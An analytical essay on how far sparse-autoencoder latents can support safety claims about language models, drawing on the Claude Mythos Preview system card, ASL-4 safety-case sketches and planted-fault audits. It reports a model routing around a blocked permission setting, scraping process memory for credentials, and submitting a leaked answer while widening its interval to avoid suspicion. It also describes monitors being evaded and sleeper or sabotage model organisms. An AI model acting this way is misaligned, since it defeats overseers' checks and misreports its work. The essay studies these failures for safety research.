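Nobody can yet prove a useful guarantee for a full-size language model, so developers who use decompositions in safety assessments have to argue from the latents they have found and labelled. How much the remainder matters then depends on what they claim:

- A *presence* claim is that the model represented something, for example that a latent for concealment was active while it wrote a reply.
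- A *mediation* claim is that this affected the model's behaviour, for example that suppressing the latent makes the model disclose more.
- An *absence* claim is that something did not happen anywhere in the model, for example that it computed nothing deceptive.

### When a latent stays silent

Suppose a model conceals something in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and researchers monitor a latent labelled "concealment" (all the numbers are invented).

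| | Concealment | No concealment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Latent silent | 60 | 9,898 | 9,958 |

When the latent is active, the model is concealing something 95 percent of the time, so it is fairly safe to claim that concealment is present. When the latent is inactive, the chance of concealment is 60 in 9,958, or 0.6 percent. The chance was 1 percent before anyone checked the latent, so its inactivity is very weak evidence that the model is concealing nothing.

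Any part of the remainder could have caused the 60 misses, including the label gap. Anthropic's brain-sciences latent, for example, did not activate on most text about neuroscience.

With a much worse dictionary, the latent might catch only 20 of the 100 cases, with one false alarm. It would still be right 95 percent of the time when it fires, but the chance of concealment when it doesn't fire would drop only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. A claim that the model *never* conceals anything is even harder to support, because a single missed case makes it false.

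Presence claims can also be wrong. The latent may be mislabeled, other latents may cancel its effect, or it may respond to text *about* concealment when the model is concealing nothing. But researchers can check for these problems in the cases where the latent fires, without knowing what the dictionary misses.

The remainder only partly undermines claims that a latent mediates a behaviour. If suppressing the latent changes the model's behaviour, the effect is real however large the residual is. The explanation for the effect is less certain, because the latent's direction may overlap with features that have no latent of their own. Finding one route to a behaviour also doesn't rule out others. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a deception circuit is reported as completely removed, but a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

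### Findings from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains all three kinds of claim. The company released this language model only to selected partners, largely because it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and used it alongside several other tools.

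One presence claim concerns a session in which a safety check had blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned a workaround that left the setting for the user to add. As it wrote this plan, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of them. A second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic therefore concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who had only the label "secrecy" could easily have inferred that belief.

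In another session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code, so it searched a running program's memory for them. The researchers adjusted a latent for "unsafe and risky code" and reran the session. Weakening the latent reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means to do the task. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The latent clearly affects the behaviour, but the direction of the effect can't be predicted from its label.

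The absence claim comes from a session where the model was not supposed to read database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up. But the card reports that during the original search, "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

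This is a modest claim about one moment, and it is plausible on other grounds, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time. But the fact that the latents didn't fire is useful evidence only if they probably would have fired during a deliberate search. Researchers could test this by collecting cases where the model breaks such a rule on purpose and counting how often the latents don't fire. The card's summary of methods gives neither the number of latents nor the FVU, so readers can't judge even roughly how much the SAE leaves out.

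Anthropic also used latents to monitor the model's training. The process began with a list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and worked as follows:

1. Find latents for each concept by comparing pairs of contrasting texts.
2. Sample transcripts from training, and flag those where a latent's peak activity is in the top 1 percent of a reference set.
3. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and drop groups where the latent fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept.
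4. Review the most concerning groups by hand.

The search turned up some surprising cases. In one, the model lacked the tool to delete some files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so a check on the result alone might well have passed it. But every step narrows the search, so a training run that produced no alarming groups could still contain plenty of misbehaviour.

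The same caution applies to a figure on whether the model recognised tests. In a filtered set of simulated conversations, 83.0 percent of the model's turns contained no sign that it thought it was being evaluated, 7.6 percent contained one and 9.4 percent were ambiguous. The researchers looked for signs in the model's text and in descriptions of its activations taken at the start of each turn. The 83 percent would therefore include turns where awareness arose later or the describing tool missed it, unless the model mentioned it. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details, but regards consistent mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the model represents it, which is again a claim that something is present.

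The card also says that the researchers studied early versions, whose behaviour "may not be fully representative of the behavior of the final version".

### The partial-coverage problem

Barez and colleagues use two hypothetical cases to show how an incomplete analysis can create false confidence. In one, researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computations, find no circuit for deception and announce that there isn't one, though it could be in the other 70 percent. In the other, a team examines the 1,000 latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour in a model that has had safety training. It finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But latents with harmless-looking labels can also contribute to deception, and the team did not examine those.

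The second case is more realistic, because nobody knows how to calculate a percentage of a model's computations. The team can choose only from latents that the dictionary contains, and it chooses them by labels whose scores may change with the next random sample. To show that the model became safer, the team would also need the same analysis from before the safety training. Even that comparison might mislead, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during Mythos Preview's training, so a latent that was harmless in the earlier version may be harmful in the later one.

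Olah estimates that more than a billion features are missing. These are the rarest features, which makes the problem worse, because whatever a model uses to carry out a dangerous plan may also be very rare in ordinary text.

A larger dictionary wouldn't fully solve the problem. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE or transcoder is a stand-in for the model, and two networks can produce the same output in different ways. The model may therefore contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks, even if the reconstruction is very accurate. They also warn that capable models might learn to store information in ways that resist published interpretability methods. The misses would then be concentrated in the cases that researchers most want to catch.

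One recommendation is that reports state what the analysis covered and word the conclusion to match. One suggested wording is "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". This describes the search accurately and leaves readers to decide how much weight to give such a search.

### A safety case built on latents

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2024 Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on Anthropic's alignment blog. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm. The sketches are for models so capable that their developer can no longer argue that they are unable to sabotage its work. One sketch relies on interpretability.

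It reads as if the experiments had already succeeded, but they are hypothetical. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Train an SAE or something similar on the model.
2. Find latents of concern, using automatic labels and looking at what becomes active when researchers instruct or push the model to misbehave. Latents of *high* concern represent things like the intention to carry out a harmful plan. Latents of *medium* concern, such as one for deception, are a problem only in some contexts.
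3. Build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and show that switching off the latents of concern stops the harmful behaviour in all of them.
4. Adjust latents related to truth so that the model becomes confident that it is in a test, or that nobody is watching, and check that it isn't hiding abilities or intentions.
5. Monitor the latents in use. If those of high concern activate more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
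6. Test the whole method with a game in which one team tries to build a misaligned model that the other team's checks don't catch.

The intended conclusion is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the monitor.

The sketch doesn't require a complete dictionary. A missing latent doesn't weaken the argument if every route to sabotage also passes through at least one latent that the monitor covers. The sketch therefore needs to show only that no route avoids the monitor. This is easier to test than whether the dictionary is complete, and steps 3 and 6 test it, but it is still a claim that something doesn't exist.

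Critics focused on this point when the sketch appeared. One commenter objected that if sabotage stops when a latent is switched off, the latent contributes to sabotage in those models, but sabotage may still be possible without it. Another combination of latents might produce the same behaviour, the dictionary might lack a relevant feature, or the mechanism might be of a kind that latents don't describe. The commenter also expected the evidence to weaken as models become more capable and find more ways to cause harm.

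Some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the method works in all 20 model organisms tested. If these were a random sample of the ways a model might come to commit sabotage, researchers could be 95 percent confident that the method would fail in fewer than 14 percent of those ways. A failure rate close to 14 percent would be high when a failure could be catastrophic, and the sample isn't random, because it contains only the kinds of sabotage that someone thought of and managed to train.

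Another commenter was more optimistic, provided that the latent was necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a varied and realistic set of model organisms, and that the researchers had found it without much tuning on those cases. The commenter would then be more than 80 percent confident that it would catch any particular attempt. If the developer shut the model down after catching an attempt, this would cut the risk by more than a factor of five. However, the commenter thought it unlikely that anyone would find such a latent.

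A more practical difficulty, raised in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, is that the latents of high concern are the hardest to learn and label. The sketch requires that these latents almost never fire in normal use. But dictionary learning generally learns only what occurs in its training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of a latent firing.

To get around this, Goldowsky-Dill suggested training the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write itself. Researchers could also prompt the model to behave badly, or alter its activations until it does. But a latent learned in one of these ways has to mean the same thing in real use. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would find it hard to become highly confident. Medium-concern latents are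 easier, because researchers can use harmless examples of deception, such as a model lying while it plays a shady car salesman.

A defender of the sketch agreed in a reply that finding high-concern latents was an open problem and might not be solvable, but suggested that a rule combining several latents might work better. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a latent for harmful intent is active and latents for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms, but the monitor could also miss a real attempt if the fiction latents were active during it.

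The sketch also requires that nobody use the latents in training, since a model might otherwise learn to misbehave without activating them. One commenter noted that this must rule out indirect uses too, such as using the latents to choose training data. Anthropic came close to this boundary with Mythos Preview. It never used the latents as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems that it had found with their help. Fixing a known problem is reasonable, but each of these fixes leaves in place any misbehaviour that the latents can't detect.

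Grosse was open about these weaknesses, writing that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### One imperfect method among several

In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against the view that interpretability is the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, which he had previously held. The view is appealing because a deceptive AI system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its own internal processes seems much harder. Nanda objected that it holds behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Decompositions have reconstruction errors and miss things, and rigorously proving that a model contains no circuit for deception seems extremely hard. He asked whether one would have to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of a model before concluding that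 nothing was hidden in the rest.

Nanda accepts most of the case against absence claims but doesn't think safety should depend on them. In Nanda's view, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will give high reliability against a system far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough. (Nanda suggests that "high reliability" could mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe.) But flawed methods can still help, particularly with less powerful systems, and interpretability may catch things that other methods miss.

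There is good evidence that other methods are flawed too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports tests of a monitor, a language model that reads Mythos Preview's transcripts and flags suspicious ones. In one test, Mythos Preview completed 69 forbidden side tasks, and the current version of the monitor flagged 93 percent of them. But a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and the monitor flagged roughly 0 percent of attacks that used the best strategy from that exercise.

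How much a second method helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that each method misses 30 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 9 percent of dangerous actions escape both methods. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5 percent do. If they always miss the same actions, 30 percent escape both, and the second method adds nothing.

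In practice, latent-based and text-based monitoring could well miss the same things, because Claude models both sorted the transcripts that latents had flagged and read the transcripts in the text-based monitoring. On the other hand, one commenter on Nanda's argument pointed out that developers put a lot of work into making a model's *words* sound friendly. The internal activity gets less of this pressure, so it may be more revealing in commercial models than in the models that researchers build for experiments. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result that fits this, in which researchers could detect planted "sleeper agent" behaviour from a model's activations although standard behavioural tests missed it. That method did not need a full decomposition.

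Another commenter proposed avoiding absence claims by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understand 99.9 percent of it, they can discard the 0.1 percent that might contain deception. In principle this is a good way to handle the residual, and it resembles the suggestion in ICE to replace a classifier's last layers with the approximation.

The obstacle is that nobody is close to explaining 99.9 percent. According to one reply, the best explanations account for 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models that they try to explain. Judging by how much performance GPT-4 lost when it ran on reconstructions at a single layer, what remained might not be very useful.

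A second reply pointed out that discarding the residual still leaves the label gap, which a very capable system might exploit to pass something through the part that researchers believe they understand. To close the gap, researchers would have to run the model on what the labels predict, which would damage its performance much more than discarding the residual does.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones. A large remainder matters much less for discovery, because if an SAE shows that a model represents something nobody thought to look for, that finding is still true even if the SAE missed many other things. The guilt latent that fired when Mythos Preview emptied its files is a discovery of roughly this kind, although the search began from a list of known concepts. It revealed a training problem for researchers to fix,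 which is useful even if they can't say how many similar problems remain.

### Planting faults to measure the miss rate

Researchers can measure what an audit misses by running it blind. One team plants a fault in a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is. If the auditors examine enough models, including some without faults, researchers can calculate both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

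Anthropic describes several exercises that tested its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models:

| Models | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 | subtle misalignment, with extensive efforts to make it hard to discover | human investigators found it and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ten different instructions | odd behaviours, produced by the instructions alone | an automated audit found 7 of 10 |
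| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | subtle misalignment from a realistic training process | an automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus two harmless ones | attempts to undermine Anthropic, without training to hide this | a person and an automated auditor found all three and flagged neither harmless version |
| One further model | bugs inserted into code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file | the audit missed it |

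Anthropic says its audits succeeded in every exercise before the latest. Each succeeded overall, but the second audit missed three of the ten faults, including a form of deliberate underperformance in research, which is relevant to the company's main concerns. (The text counts four exercises in all, but the footnote on the earlier ones already describes four.)

The audits missed 4 of 19 faults, counting each model or instruction separately. If these were a random sample of possible faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 6 to 46 percent. But the sample was far from random and the methods changed between exercises, so the real uncertainty is greater than even this wide interval suggests.

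A better dictionary might not have helped in the latest failure. The model behaved badly only after several sessions that shared a memory file, and the audit never created that situation. If the model doesn't do the relevant computation during the audit, no latent can reveal it, however complete the dictionary is. A claim that a behaviour is absent therefore has to cover the inputs that researchers didn't try as well as the activity that they couldn't explain. Anthropic similarly concludes that its assessment "may not detect concerning behaviors that occur rarely or not at all" in its audits and trial use. However, the company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to produce it.

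These exercises tested whole audits, which combine many tools, so they don't measure how often latents miss a fault. Researchers could measure that by giving two groups of auditors the same planted faults, one group with access to the latents and the other with everything except the latents. The few existing comparisons of this kind are not encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which internal tools, including language models trained to describe activations, gave no clear advantage to automated agents that investigate models.

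### The weight of internal evidence in risk reports

A risk report has to judge the overall risk, not just list findings as a system card does. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models taking autonomous actions leading to a catastrophe to be very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals as the main protections. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

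This verdict depends partly on the absence claim that Mythos Preview has no significant coherent misaligned goals. "Coherent" means roughly that the model pursues the same goals in most situations. The verdict relies much more on how the model behaved in tests and in real work inside the company, what monitoring found during training, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly than it does on latents. The remainder would be a serious problem if the verdict relied mainly on latents.

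Internal evidence has a supporting role. Anthropic writes that, for earlier models, it is "further reassured" by "the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done. Internal evidence matters more in addressing one weakness of behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic first addresses this with evidence from real use inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. It then suppresses the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation and repeats the tests.

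Suppressing the model's representations of being tested led to modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. This is sound evidence that those representations mediate some of the model's behaviour. But it counts as evidence against hidden, worse behaviour only if suppressing them really makes the model believe that the situation is genuine. Another representation of being tested in the remainder would be enough to undermine that inference. The researchers acknowledge that they "do not have direct evidence" that the technique would reliably detect such misalignment. They also didn't apply it in their most realistic tests.

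The remainder therefore weakens this verdict only slightly, because the verdict depends so little on decompositions. But behavioural evidence also has gaps, some of them where a better view of the model's internals would help most. The report suggests measuring coherence by the share of possible inputs that would be seen to trigger misaligned computation "if we had perfect interpretability". Without that, a model that is misaligned only in rare situations could pass even a demanding audit, since it would behave well on nearly everything the auditors tried. For this kind of misalignment, Anthropic relies relatively more on internal trial use and monitoring.
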